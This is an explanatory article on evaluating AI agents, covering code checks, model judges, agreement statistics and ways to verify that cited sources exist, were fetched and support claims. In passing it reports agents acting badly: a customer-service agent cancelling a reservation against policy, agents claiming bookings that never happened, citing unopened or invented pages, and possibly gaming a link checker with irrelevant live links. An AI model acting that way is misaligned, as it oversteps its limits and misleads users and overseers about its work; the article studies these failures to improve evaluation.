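# Verifiable Checks, Rubrics and Model Judges in the Evaluation of AI Agents

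## How agents are graded, and three meanings of "objective"

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task over many steps. It calls tools, such as a web search, a file editor or a booking database, and uses the results to choose its next step. Developers measure how well an agent works by grading it on a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks. Ordinary programs do some of the grading, such as checking that a file exists or that a database row changed. Other parts require judgement, and because human experts are slow and expensive, evaluators often use another language model instead. A benchmark score may combine both kinds of grading.

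An agent's run produces more than one thing to grade. The trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. The final output is what the user receives at the end, such as a report or a reply. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, adds the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. The final output may not match the outcome. For example, an agent can write "Your flight has been booked" when the database contains no reservation.

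Suppose a user asks a research agent whether heat pumps save energy. The agent searches the web, opens some pages and writes a report containing the sentence "Heat pumps cut household heating energy use by 31 per cent", with a link to a field trial. The trial's page reads, "Among homes that completed the trial, heating energy use fell by 31 per cent." The page is a fetched source because a tool returned its text to the agent during the run, and the trace records this. The report's sentence has a real source and the right number, but it omits the condition that the figure covers only homes that completed the trial.

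*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports a second case, from an actual experiment on tau2-bench. In this benchmark, a simulated customer talks to a service agent that can read and change a database and must follow a written policy. In one airline task, the customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow it to cancel. In one run, the agent called the cancellation tool anyway, and the database recorded the cancellation. The conversation ended politely, and a language model grading it gave it a pass.

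### Code checks, model judges and people

A code check is a test that a program runs without calling a model, so the same input always gets the same verdict. For the heat-pump report, a code check could search the trace to see whether the agent fetched the linked page. For the airline agent, it could look up the reservation's status in the database. Unit tests on software that an agent wrote and counts of the agent's turns are also code checks. Anthropic lists speed, low cost and easy debugging among the strengths of code checks. Its main criticism is that they are brittle, because a program that compares an answer with an expected pattern will reject correct answers that take another form.

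A model judge, also called LLM-as-a-judge, is a language model prompted to grade an output or a trace. The prompt may contain only a broad question, such as whether the report is accurate and well sourced, or it may include a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with weights. The judge usually marks each criterion, such as "The report states how many homes took part" or "the agent explained why it could not cancel", as met or not met. Model judges can handle free text and open-ended tasks, but their verdicts can vary from one call to the next, and Anthropic recommends calibrating them against human experts.

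For that calibration, an evaluator compares a grader's verdicts with reference labels, which are verdicts assumed to be correct. People usually supply these labels, though a tester can also deliberately plant a fault in a piece of work and so know that it should fail. Anthropic advises using deterministic graders where possible, model judges where necessary, and human graders sparingly, for additional validation.

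### Repeatability, agreement and validity

Anthropic's list of the strengths of code checks has separate entries for "Objective" and "Reproducible", which suggests they mean different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* distinguishes several conceptions of objectivity, including faithfulness to facts and freedom from personal bias. Under the first, an objective claim describes some aspect of the world correctly. Freedom from personal bias is a weaker requirement, since an unbiased claim can still be false.

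"Objective" can refer to any of three properties of a grader. Repeatability is how often a grader returns the same verdict on the same input. Inter-grader agreement is how often different competent graders independently reach the same verdict. Validity is whether a verdict tracks the property people take it to measure. Cronbach and Meehl described this idea for psychological tests in 1955 and called it construct validity.

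Checks written in code are repeatable by construction, and model judges can come close. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier studies in which judges returned the same verdict more than 95 per cent of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70 per cent of the time at temperature 1. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, so an evaluator can make a judge much more repeatable by changing one setting, which is a reason to doubt how much repeatability proves.

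Automated checks can give repeatable verdicts and still disagree with each other. Two engineers might each write a program to test whether a report is "well sourced". One program passes any report with at least one link in every paragraph. The other passes a report only if most of its links lead to universities or government bodies. A report with a newspaper link in every paragraph and no other links will always pass the first program and fail the second. Neither program has a bug, but the engineers defined "well sourced" differently. Anthropic addresses this problem by defining a good task as one where two domain experts would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict.

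In a variant of the heat-pump case, the fetched page contains "31 per cent" only once, as the share of households that dropped out of the trial. A string-matching program, a model judge and a hurried human reviewer each check only whether the number appears in the source. All three pass the claim, and would do so again if they repeated the check. Repeatability and inter-grader agreement are perfect, but the verdict is wrong because the graders share a shortcut. Agreement is evidence of validity only to the extent that the graders would not all make the same mistake.

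Real judges show the same gap. Norman and colleagues had models choose the better of two answers, showing each pair in both orders, so a judge that ignored order would choose the first-listed answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest test-retest reliability of the 16 judges they re-ran (0.992, where 1 is perfect), yet the first-listed answer's share of wins was 19 percentage points away from one half. Test-retest reliability can miss this bias because even a judge that always chose the first answer would score perfectly.

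Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested this more directly by asking seven model judges whether scientific claims overreached their evidence, then editing the claims. Some edits changed only features such as register or length, which should not affect the verdict. Others changed what was claimed, such as by widening "in this basin" to "in all basins" or deleting the conditions under which researchers had observed an effect. Human annotators decided which way each edit should move the verdict. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5 per cent of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9 per cent of the edits that should have changed it. Part of the gap comes from the cut-off used to turn graded scores into verdicts, which kept the judges steady on at least 90 per cent of harmless edits. A more sensitive cut-off would have caught more of the real changes.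 Still, a judge that is steady on harmless edits can miss the deletion of a condition such as "among homes that completed the trial".

Code checks fail in the same way, only more consistently. The grader for CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published computational results, expected 96.124991… and rejected "96.12". Every copy of the program would have rejected that answer on every run. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench. It scored 95 per cent after Anthropic fixed this and other defects in the tasks and grading and gave the agent a less restrictive setup, so it is unknown how much of the rise came from fixing the rounding problem alone.

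A code check can work correctly and still have a misleading label. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents a calculator that occasionally returned wrong results, and used code to label whether an agent had verified them. The code counted a check when the agent repeated an earlier calculation. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, but the agent carried on with 6 without comment and reached the correct final answer. The code recorded no check, which was accurate because the agent had not repeated a calculation, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the agent had trusted the faulty result. The validity of a code check therefore depends on how people interpret and use its verdict.

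### Counting a grader's errors

A grader gives a false pass when it passes work whose reference label is a fail, and a false fail when it fails work whose reference label is a pass. The following invented figures describe a model judge on 100 runs of the airline agent, of which 90 were sound and 10 broke the policy.

| | Reference label: pass | Reference label: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes the run | 88 | 8 (false passes) | 96 |
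| Judge fails the run | 2 (false fails) | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge and the reference labels agree on 88 + 2 = 90 runs, so raw agreement is 90 per cent. A rule that passes every run without reading it also agrees with the labels on 90 runs. When most work passes, the sound runs largely determine the agreement figure, and the faulty runs, which the grader is there to catch, barely affect it. The table is invented, but the problem also occurs in real data. In Im's data, answering "compliant" for every run would have matched the human labels on policy compliance an estimated 68.8 per cent of the time.

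The remedy is to measure the grader's accuracy on sound and faulty work separately. Sensitivity is the share of faulty work that the grader fails, here 2 of 10, or 20 per cent. Specificity is the share of sound work that it passes, here 88 of 90, or 97.8 per cent. (Papers that treat "pass" as the positive class swap the two names.) Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, here 58.9 per cent. The rule that passes everything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 100 per cent, so its balanced accuracy is 50 per cent, the same as a coin toss. Published tables report false passes as a share of either the faulty runs or all runs, so the eight false passes here could appear as 80 per cent or 8 per cent.

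Suppose a stricter judge fails 9 of the 10 faulty runs and passes 78 of the 90 sound ones. Its raw agreement is 87 per cent, lower than that of the lenient judge or the rule that passes every run unread, but its balanced accuracy is 88.3 per cent. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a real choice of this sort at Meta. Among 1,000 labelled responses, 83 violated a safety rule. One judge caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses, while another caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. The more lenient judge has the higher raw accuracy, 90 per cent to 85, but the stricter one has the higher balanced accuracy, 81 per cent to 75. Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, and a team that must pay a human to review every flagged run might reasonably weigh them differently.

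Many studies report Cohen's kappa instead, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader assigned passes and fails at random but at its usual rate. In the table, the judge passes 96 per cent of runs and 90 per cent are passes according to the reference labels, so pₑ = 0.96 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.868. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868), or about 0.24, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The rule that passes everything has a kappa of exactly 0.

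Kappa thus exposes the empty rule, but it also changes with the share of faulty work, even when the grader's behaviour stays the same. The stricter judge has a kappa of 0.51 on these 100 runs. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would have a kappa of 0.77 if half the runs were faulty and about 0.10 if one in a hundred were. Im observed the effect in two human annotators, who labelled 120 runs for policy compliance, met to clarify the criterion, and labelled the runs again. Their raw agreement rose from 0.650 to 0.742, but kappa fell from 0.317 to 0.306 because both now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* (2024) attributes the problem to the formula's assumption that raters always guess, which gives two experts no credit for correctly recognising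 that most cases are positive.

Kappa suits comparisons between two graders of equal standing when nobody knows which of them is right. When the reference labels can be trusted, sensitivity and specificity are more informative, and Collot and colleagues argue that correcting for chance is then irrelevant. None of these measures can be more reliable than the labels used to compute it. If the annotators who labelled the airline runs misread the policy, a judge that makes the same mistake will appear highly accurate.

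### What would settle it?

A piece of an agent's work has many properties, so it is more useful to ask about each property than to ask whether the work as a whole can be graded objectively. For each one, we can ask what information would settle it and whether a program alone can determine the answer from that information.

A program can check whether the agent cancelled the reservation by reading the airline's database. Whether the agent was allowed to cancel depends on the policy and the facts of the booking. A program can check that too once someone has turned the relevant clause into a rule, which is harder for some clauses than for others. No database field records whether a refusal was considerate.

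In the heat-pump report, the trace shows whether the agent opened the page it cites, and the page's text shows whether "31 per cent" occurs in it. It is harder to tell whether the page supports the sentence, meaning that its text gives adequate grounds for the claim that cites it. Anyone can read the text, but they still have to decide whether a result from homes that completed a trial is good enough for a claim about households in general, and two specialists in energy research could read the same page and disagree.

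## What code can verify about a citation

Someone who asks whether a claim traces to a source may be asking any of seven questions:

1. Does the claim carry a citation?
2. Does the cited address resolve, meaning that a server returns a page for it?
3. Did the agent fetch that page during this run?
4. Do the words or figures in the claim occur in the fetched text?
5. Does the text support the claim?
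6. Did the claim come from the source, or did the agent add the source afterwards?
7. Is the source reliable and current?

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace an agent's evidence, lists several conditions that current systems often conflate, including whether a citation is present, whether the source is relevant and whether it supports the claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates provenance coverage, the share of claims a reader can trace to a source, from provenance soundness, whether the cited sources support the claims. With the right data, a program can answer questions 1 to 4 or come close. Questions 5 to 7 depend on what the text means, how the agent arrived at the claim and how good the source is.

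### Finding the citation

A program needs only the final report to check whether a claim has a citation. It splits the text into sentences, finds the links and assigns each link to a sentence. Many agents write in Markdown, a plain-text format that puts a link's text in square brackets and its address in round brackets. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes a parser that turns a Markdown report into a tree of its parts and extracts the citations from it. A cruder program that searches for any string starting with "http" may include a closing bracket or full stop in the address, which makes a good link look broken.

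Determining which sentences a link supports is harder. If a paragraph has four sentences and one link at the end, the link may cover all four or only the last. A program that applies the link only to the last sentence will wrongly fail the other three if the writer meant to cover them, while one that applies it to all four will pass any sentence the writer added without a source. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this guesswork by having the agent's software record where each claim starts and ends in the answer, along with the passage it cites. Only evaluators who control the agent's software can use this method.

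Even this basic check catches failures. *Cited but Not Verified* found that fewer than half of the open-source models it tested managed to write a cited report in a single attempt.

### Checking that the address resolves

A program checks a web address by sending the server a request and reading the three-digit status code in the reply. It usually starts with a HEAD request, which returns the status without the page, and sends a full GET request if the server rejects the first one. A code of 200 means the request succeeded, and codes in the 300s redirect the program to another address. A 404 means the server found no page at the address, a 403 means it refused access, and a 429 means it received too many requests.

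An address can return a status code of 200 even when the expected page is gone. Meehan (2022), in *Diving into Digital Ephemera*, compared the status codes of 217 addresses from a 2005 Library of Congress web archive with what she saw in a browser. About 73 per cent of the addresses that returned 200 still had the expected content. For another 18 per cent, the original site had gone completely. A domain can change hands, and the new owner's site will also return 200. Many of the pages that returned 404 had only moved to a new address. Most of an agent's citations are much newer than these 17-year-old addresses, so fewer of them should have moved or changed.

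Link checkers also raise false alarms. *Archiving URLs*, a guide on Gwern.net, says a routine check of that site would produce several hundred warnings about Wikipedia links that merely redirect. There would be more warnings for sites whose robots.txt file, which sets rules for automated visitors, forbids the check. Academic publishers often return a 403 error to a program but show a human visitor the article or a paywall.

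### How many cited addresses fail

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) ran this kind of check on a large scale in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They analysed existing reports by ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on DRBench, a benchmark of 100 research tasks in Chinese and English. Two of the systems were deep research agents, which search and read over many steps before writing a long report, and the other eight were language models with web search. The researchers also gave three models questions from ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions written by specialists in 32 fields.

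They counted an address as non-resolving if the server returned an error other than 403, or if the connection failed or timed out. They then looked up each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They called the address stale if the archive held a copy from any date, and hallucinated if it held none.

On DRBench, 5.4 to 18.5 per cent of the URLs a system cited did not resolve, and 3.0 to 13.3 per cent apparently never existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate on both measures. The highest rates among the other nine systems were 10.1 and 8.8 per cent, respectively. On ExpertQA, 8.2 per cent of URLs did not resolve, ranging from 5.4 per cent in business to 11.4 per cent in theology.

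The abstract gives the DRBench sample as 53,090 addresses from ten models and agents, but the counts in the paper's table of models add up to 23,269. The larger number probably covers the whole DRBench collection, which has outputs from 23 systems. Rao and colleagues excluded 13 of these systems. For three of the 13, their method labelled every address hallucinated, which they took as a sign that those three had not really searched the web. The range of 3 to 13 per cent therefore covers the remaining ten systems. The ExpertQA counts do add up to the stated 168,021, but the researchers took those addresses from the providers' records of search results and sources, so some may belong to pages that the answers never cited.

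### Did the missing pages ever exist?

The paper describes its hallucination rate as a lower bound, but the method can also overestimate the rate. If a real page disappeared before the Wayback Machine saved it, the method labels its address hallucinated, which the paper acknowledges in a footnote. A stray bracket in an extracted address has the same effect, because the faulty address neither resolves nor appears in the archive.

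The authors' main argument for a lower bound is that they left out doubtful cases, such as the 403 responses. When they opened 600 addresses with unclear status codes in an automated browser, they classed 99.7 per cent of the 403s as not dead. But if nearly all of those pages exist, leaving them out of the failures misses very few dead links. The main study also counted 429s and failed connections as non-resolving, although the browser test classed 99.1 per cent of the 429s and 52.3 per cent of the failed connections as not dead. Most of the 429s came from Reddit, and the authors corrected for this on ExpertQA by counting all Reddit addresses as live.

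Other errors make the rate too low. For 83.8 per cent of the 403s, the browser reached only a paywall or a block page on a working site. A site that blocks programs before it looks for the page would respond the same way to an invented address. Some sites also return 200 and their home page for any address, so an invented link to them looks live. It is unclear which errors are larger, so the figure of 3 to 13 per cent is better read as a rough estimate than as a minimum.

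It is also an estimate for older models, which newer ones have since replaced. The DRBench reports came from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's deep research agent of the same period, while the ExpertQA answers came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, including models released between February and May 2026. It found that the share of cited addresses that came from the model's memory instead of its search results ranged from under 1 per cent to 5 per cent. An address from memory may still be real, so this is not the share that were invented, but it suggests that current systems invent few addresses.

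### Giving the agent a link checker

Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, a link checker of 83 lines of Python. According to its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, urlhealth labels an address "live" if it returns a 200 response. If the address returns a 404, the program searches the Wayback Machine and labels the address "dead" if it finds a copy and "likely hallucinated" if it does not. It labels an address "unknown" after any other response.

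The researchers let three models call this tool while answering 435 ExpertQA questions, so that the models could replace bad links before finishing. The table gives percentages of addresses.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-resolving without the tool | 4.9 | 6.1 | 16.0 |
| Non-resolving with the tool, as the text reports it | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| "Dead" with the tool | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
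| "Likely hallucinated" with the tool | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| "Unknown" with the tool | 20.2 | 10.3 | 19.7 |

The paper's main result is that the tool cut non-resolving addresses to under 1 per cent for all three models. In the breakdown for GPT-5.1, however, "dead" and "likely hallucinated" addresses add up to 2.4 per cent. The breakdown covers every address the models proposed, perhaps including some they later dropped, which might explain the mismatch.

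The headline figure also leaves out the 10 to 20 per cent of addresses with an unknown status. In the browser test, which used unknown addresses from the earlier runs, 8.5 to 13.5 per cent were dead, depending on the model. If the same shares held here, another 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of all addresses would be dead. The drop is still large, but the same program guided the corrections and graded them. A model could score well by replacing a dead link with any live one, whether or not the new page was relevant to the claim.

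A checker does not help a model that does not use its results. In a preliminary test, the smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing URLs that the checker had already flagged, and 7.5 per cent of the links in its final answers were not live.

### Looking up what the agent fetched

A live address does not show that the agent fetched the page. A model may cite a well-known report without opening it because the address appeared in its training data. A dead address can also belong to a page that went offline after the agent read it.

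A program can use the trace to check whether the agent fetched a page it cites. It compares the cited address with the addresses of the pages that the agent's tools returned, after removing tracking codes and trailing slashes and following any redirects in the log. It must also confirm that the tool returned the document itself, because a login page or cookie notice can arrive with a success status (HTTP 200).

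This works only if the agent cannot edit the log. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a design in which the software that runs the tools writes a receipt for every call, containing the time and a hash of both the request and the result. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that will almost certainly change if even one character of the text changes. The software signs the receipt with a key that the model never sees, so the model cannot forge one. If an answer refers to a tool call that has no valid receipt, the call did not take place.

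A receipt or log entry shows that a fetch happened, but an evaluator also needs a stored copy of the text to know what the agent received. Without that copy, the evaluator has to fetch the page again and may get a revised version, a paywall or nothing. An evaluator who has both records can check the fetch offline and get the same result a year later.

Basu tested receipts and re-fetching of cited addresses on simulated runs with planted faults. Receipts exposed 94.2 per cent of invented tool calls. Re-fetching exposed only 78.4 per cent of invented sources, because of rate limits, regional blocks and changes to the pages. The faults were artificial, and each check was measured on a different kind, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much a log helps.

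A log and a citation may also both be genuine but belong to different claims. Hu and colleagues simulated this by moving claims between records. Checking the citation and the log separately caught 18 per cent of the moved claims, while checking a record that tied each claim to its passage and its run caught 99 per cent. Their method assumes that the software keeping the record does not falsify it.

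When researchers have the logs, they find that agents open few of the pages they cite. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) standardised the addresses and calculated the share of cited links that each agent had opened. It was 16 to 30 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 to 19 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.1 to 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.2 to 2.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. They could not measure this for Gemini Deep Research, which does not expose its steps.

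Search tools often return an extract from each page along with its address, so an agent can cite a page it never opened without recalling the address from memory. This is consistent with the finding of Amani and colleagues that at most 5 per cent of cited addresses come from memory. A fetch check should therefore report whether the agent opened the page, saw it only in search results or never received it. An extract counts as fetched text, but only for the words it contains.

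### Matching words and figures

A program can check a quotation by searching for it in the stored text, ignoring differences in spacing, capitalization and quotation marks. Hu and colleagues also record the position of the cited passage, so their program can extract that passage and compare it with the quotation and its hash. They altered valid records in nine ways, such as by changing the quotation, the position or the document version, and the program rejected all 144 of the altered records.

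Exact matching fails when the agent paraphrases. Hu and colleagues also tested a looser rule, which accepts a claim if at least half of its distinct words occur in the passage. On 384 human-labelled pairs of claims and passages, the rule accepted 32 per cent of the unsupported claims. In a separate test that used wording close to the source's, it accepted all 16 false claims. Word overlap is a poor test of whether a passage supports a claim, because adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning without changing any other word.

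A figure in a claim may not exactly match its source because of rounding, as happened in CORE-Bench, but a program can round the source's figure to the claim's precision before comparing the two. It can also convert units, so that 14,000 kilowatt-hours matches 50.4 gigajoules, if someone has told it which units to expect. Number formats also vary between languages. Basu attributes some errors on Chinese answers to the custom of grouping large numbers in ten-thousands.

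A calculated figure is harder to check. A report might claim that a home's energy use fell by 31 per cent and cite a page that gives only the two totals, 14,000 and 9,660 kilowatt-hours. A program could calculate the percentage change between every two numbers on the page, but 100 numbers make 9,900 ordered pairs, and some of them would probably give 31 by chance. Each allowance of this kind reduces false fails but adds false passes, so a failed match is often more useful as a prompt for someone to look at the claim than as a verdict.

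### One claim through all four checks

In the heat-pump report, the claim about the 31 per cent cut passes all four checks. The parser assigns the link to the sentence containing the claim, so the claim has a citation. The server redirects the request once and then returns 200, so the address resolves. The trace shows that the agent opened the same address, apart from a tracking code, and that the tool returned the full article. The stored text contains "31 per cent" in a sentence about heating energy use.

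Now suppose the article's next paragraph says that energy use fell by only 19 per cent across all homes in the trial, including those that dropped out. The claim still passes every check, but it is wrong about households in general. Stricter matching would not help, because the figure is on the page with the right unit and the right subject. To catch the mistake, a grader has to notice that the report omits the condition that homes completed the trial.

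## Whether a cited source supports the claim

To catch the mistake in the heat-pump claim, a grader has to compare the meaning of the claim with that of the source. Two graders can be expected to agree only if they define "support" the same way.

### The "according to" test

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) call a system's statement s "attributable to identified sources" if a generic hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s", where P is the passage or passages the system cites. For the heat-pump report, the grader asks whether someone who has read the article would accept "According to the article, heat pumps cut household heating energy use by 31 per cent."

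The test only works on a statement that makes sense by itself. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a chatbot how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and it replies, "he was 25 years old". The grader has to expand this to "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released" before comparing it with a source. Research reports contain many sentences like "This fell to 19 per cent the following year", so a grader who sees only the sentence and the source may not know what the claim is. The grader also needs to know when the statement was made, because "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2010 and is true now.

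Rashkin and colleagues trained nine annotators to apply the test in two steps. The annotators first read the output without the source and said whether they could understand it. The researchers hid the source because people who can see it tend to fill in whatever the output leaves unclear. The annotators then read the source and said whether it supported everything in the output, so a single unsupported detail meant a fail. They also had to fail any output that was misleadingly worded, lacked important context or changed even small details. The heat-pump sentence fails under this rule because it omits the condition that homes completed the trial.

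The "according to" test makes it easier to check whether a source gives adequate grounds for a claim, but someone still has to use judgement to choose the level of confidence and decide which context is important.

The researchers report moderate to high agreement between annotators, but the material was easier to judge than a research agent's citations. The annotators judged chatbot replies, news summaries and descriptions of tables, and they could set aside any source that required expert knowledge, as a research agent's sources often do.

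### Four hard cases

A claim can be stronger than its source because it widens the scope, as when "homes that completed the trial" becomes "households". It can also turn "may reduce" into "reduces", or turn a finding that homes with heat pumps used less energy into a claim that the heat pumps caused the saving. Every summary leaves something out, and nobody would fail the heat-pump sentence for omitting the name of the town where the trial took place. Omitting "that completed the trial" matters because the article's next paragraph gives a much lower figure, 19 per cent, for all homes. Without that paragraph, two careful readers might disagree about whether the omission was serious.

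Some claims need two sources. A report might say that heat pumps save more energy than loft insulation and link to a trial of each. Neither trial supports the comparison alone, but together they may if they measured the same thing in similar homes. The "according to" test allows for this because P can contain several passages. A program that checks each link separately will mark the claim as unsupported both times.

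A claim may also rest on an inference that is not stated in the source. A fall in energy use from 14,000 to 9,660 kilowatt-hours, for example, must be a fall of 31 per cent. But even simple sums can depend on background knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The addition is correct, but the reader must know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the theatrical editions.

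*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) accepts an inference only if it is transparent and logically valid. This rule would allow the 31 per cent calculation, but not the conclusion that heat pumps in every home would cut a country's heating energy by 31 per cent, because homes outside the trial may differ. The rule is less useful for judging an estimate of a household's savings that multiplies the energy saved by a typical electricity price. The arithmetic is valid, but the result depends on whether the price is a fair assumption.

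The last case is a source that reports a view in order to reject it. An article might read, "Opponents say heat pumps stop working below freezing, but the homes in this trial stayed warm at minus ten." If an agent cited it for the claim that heat pumps stop working below freezing, nearly every word of the claim would appear in the source, but the claim would fail the "according to" test because the article argues the opposite. "Some opponents say heat pumps stop working below freezing" would pass. If the article had quoted the opponents without comment, the claim would still need to attribute the view to them.

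### Support scores for 14 models

*Cited but Not Verified*, published in May 2026 by researchers at PricewaterhouseCoopers, measured whether cited sources supported the claims in reports by 14 models. The researchers gave each model web search, instructions on how to format citations, and research questions from two benchmarks, DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. Their parser paired each sentence of the report with its links, and a program fetched the linked pages.

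Each pair then went through three checks. A program tested whether the link returned accessible content. A model judge decided whether the page was on the same topic as the claim. Finally, a model judge compared the facts, numbers, dates and assertions in the claim with the page. A claim passed this last check if the page supported it or was consistent with it. It failed if the page contradicted it or did not contain the information, or if the judgment was uncertain. The table gives the percentage that passed each check.

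| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Codex | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0 | 64.9 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
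| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 60.6 | 34.3 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

For each of the 11 closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent of pages were relevant, but the share of claims supported by their cited sources ranged from 39 to 77 per cent. Scores for the three open-source models, Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B, are less reliable because these models produced so few reports. Pixtral Large succeeded on only 17 per cent of the questions.

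The judge compared each claim only with the page it cited, so the last column, which the paper calls "factual accuracy", measures whether that page supports the claim. A claim that failed may still be true.

A working link is weak evidence that the source supports the claim. Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 link checks failed, yet the judge found support for fewer than half of its claims. Newer models did not always score higher; Claude Opus 4.6 was 23 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.5.

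### More searching, less support

The researchers also varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models. The table gives the percentage of claims that the judge found supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, while the shares of working links and relevant pages both stayed above 92 per cent. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model given more pages is more likely to mix up their facts or credit a fact to the wrong page.

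The reports may also have changed. An agent that has read 50 pages can write more sentences that combine several of them, and a judge that sees one page at a time would fail those sentences even if the pages together supported them. Under either explanation, scores would fall as agents searched more. People could distinguish between the explanations by reading a sample of the failed claims and recording whether each source contradicted the claim, omitted it or supported only part of it.

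The size of the fall is also uncertain. The paper does not give the number of claims at each limit, and the starting scores of 78.6 and 80.0 per cent could come from as few as 14 and 5 claims (11 of 14 and 4 of 5). Claude Opus 4.6 also scored lower in the main comparison, at 54.2 per cent, than at any limit in this experiment. The downward trend is more credible than any single figure, at least for Claude Opus 4.6, whose score fell at almost every step. GPT-5.4's score fell mostly in two drops, between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150.

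### Why the support scores may be too low

The parser in *Cited but Not Verified* applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. A paragraph with three sentences of the agent's own reasoning, followed by a sourced fact and a link, can therefore score 25 per cent even though the source fully supports the fact. This rule favours models that link every sentence over those that put a single link at the end of a paragraph, so some of the differences between models' scores may come from where they place their links.

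Truncated sources are another possible cause. The researchers gave the relevance judge only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or about 800 words. That is usually enough to identify a page's topic but often too little to find a particular figure. If the support judge received the same shortened text, it would have marked many supported claims as unsupported while the relevance scores stayed high, which matches the results. However, the paper mentions the limit only for the relevance judge, so this explanation remains only a possibility.

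Counting "uncertain" as a fail also lowers the scores. The 52 per cent of GPT-5.4's claims that failed include some that the judge could not settle, so the result does not show that its sources contradicted all of them. The program fetched each page after the agent had finished, so some claims may have failed because the page had changed or because the program reached only a paywall. However, the judge could pass a claim that was merely "consistent" with the page, which raises the scores because consistency is a weaker requirement than support.

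How much these rules matter depends on the judge's accuracy. The researchers calibrated the support judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they do not name the model or report how often it agreed with the reviewers. If it had agreed on 90 of 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true agreement rate would still run from about 83 to 94 per cent. Verdicts that reviewers use to adjust a judge also cannot serve as an independent test of it.

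### Why another method gives higher scores

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) earlier reported much higher figures. It grades the citations in an agent's report with a method called FACT. A model judge reads the report and extracts each factual statement with the URL it cites. If several statements give the same fact and cite the same URL, the judge keeps only one. A tool then fetches the page, and the judge decides whether it contains enough evidence for the statement.

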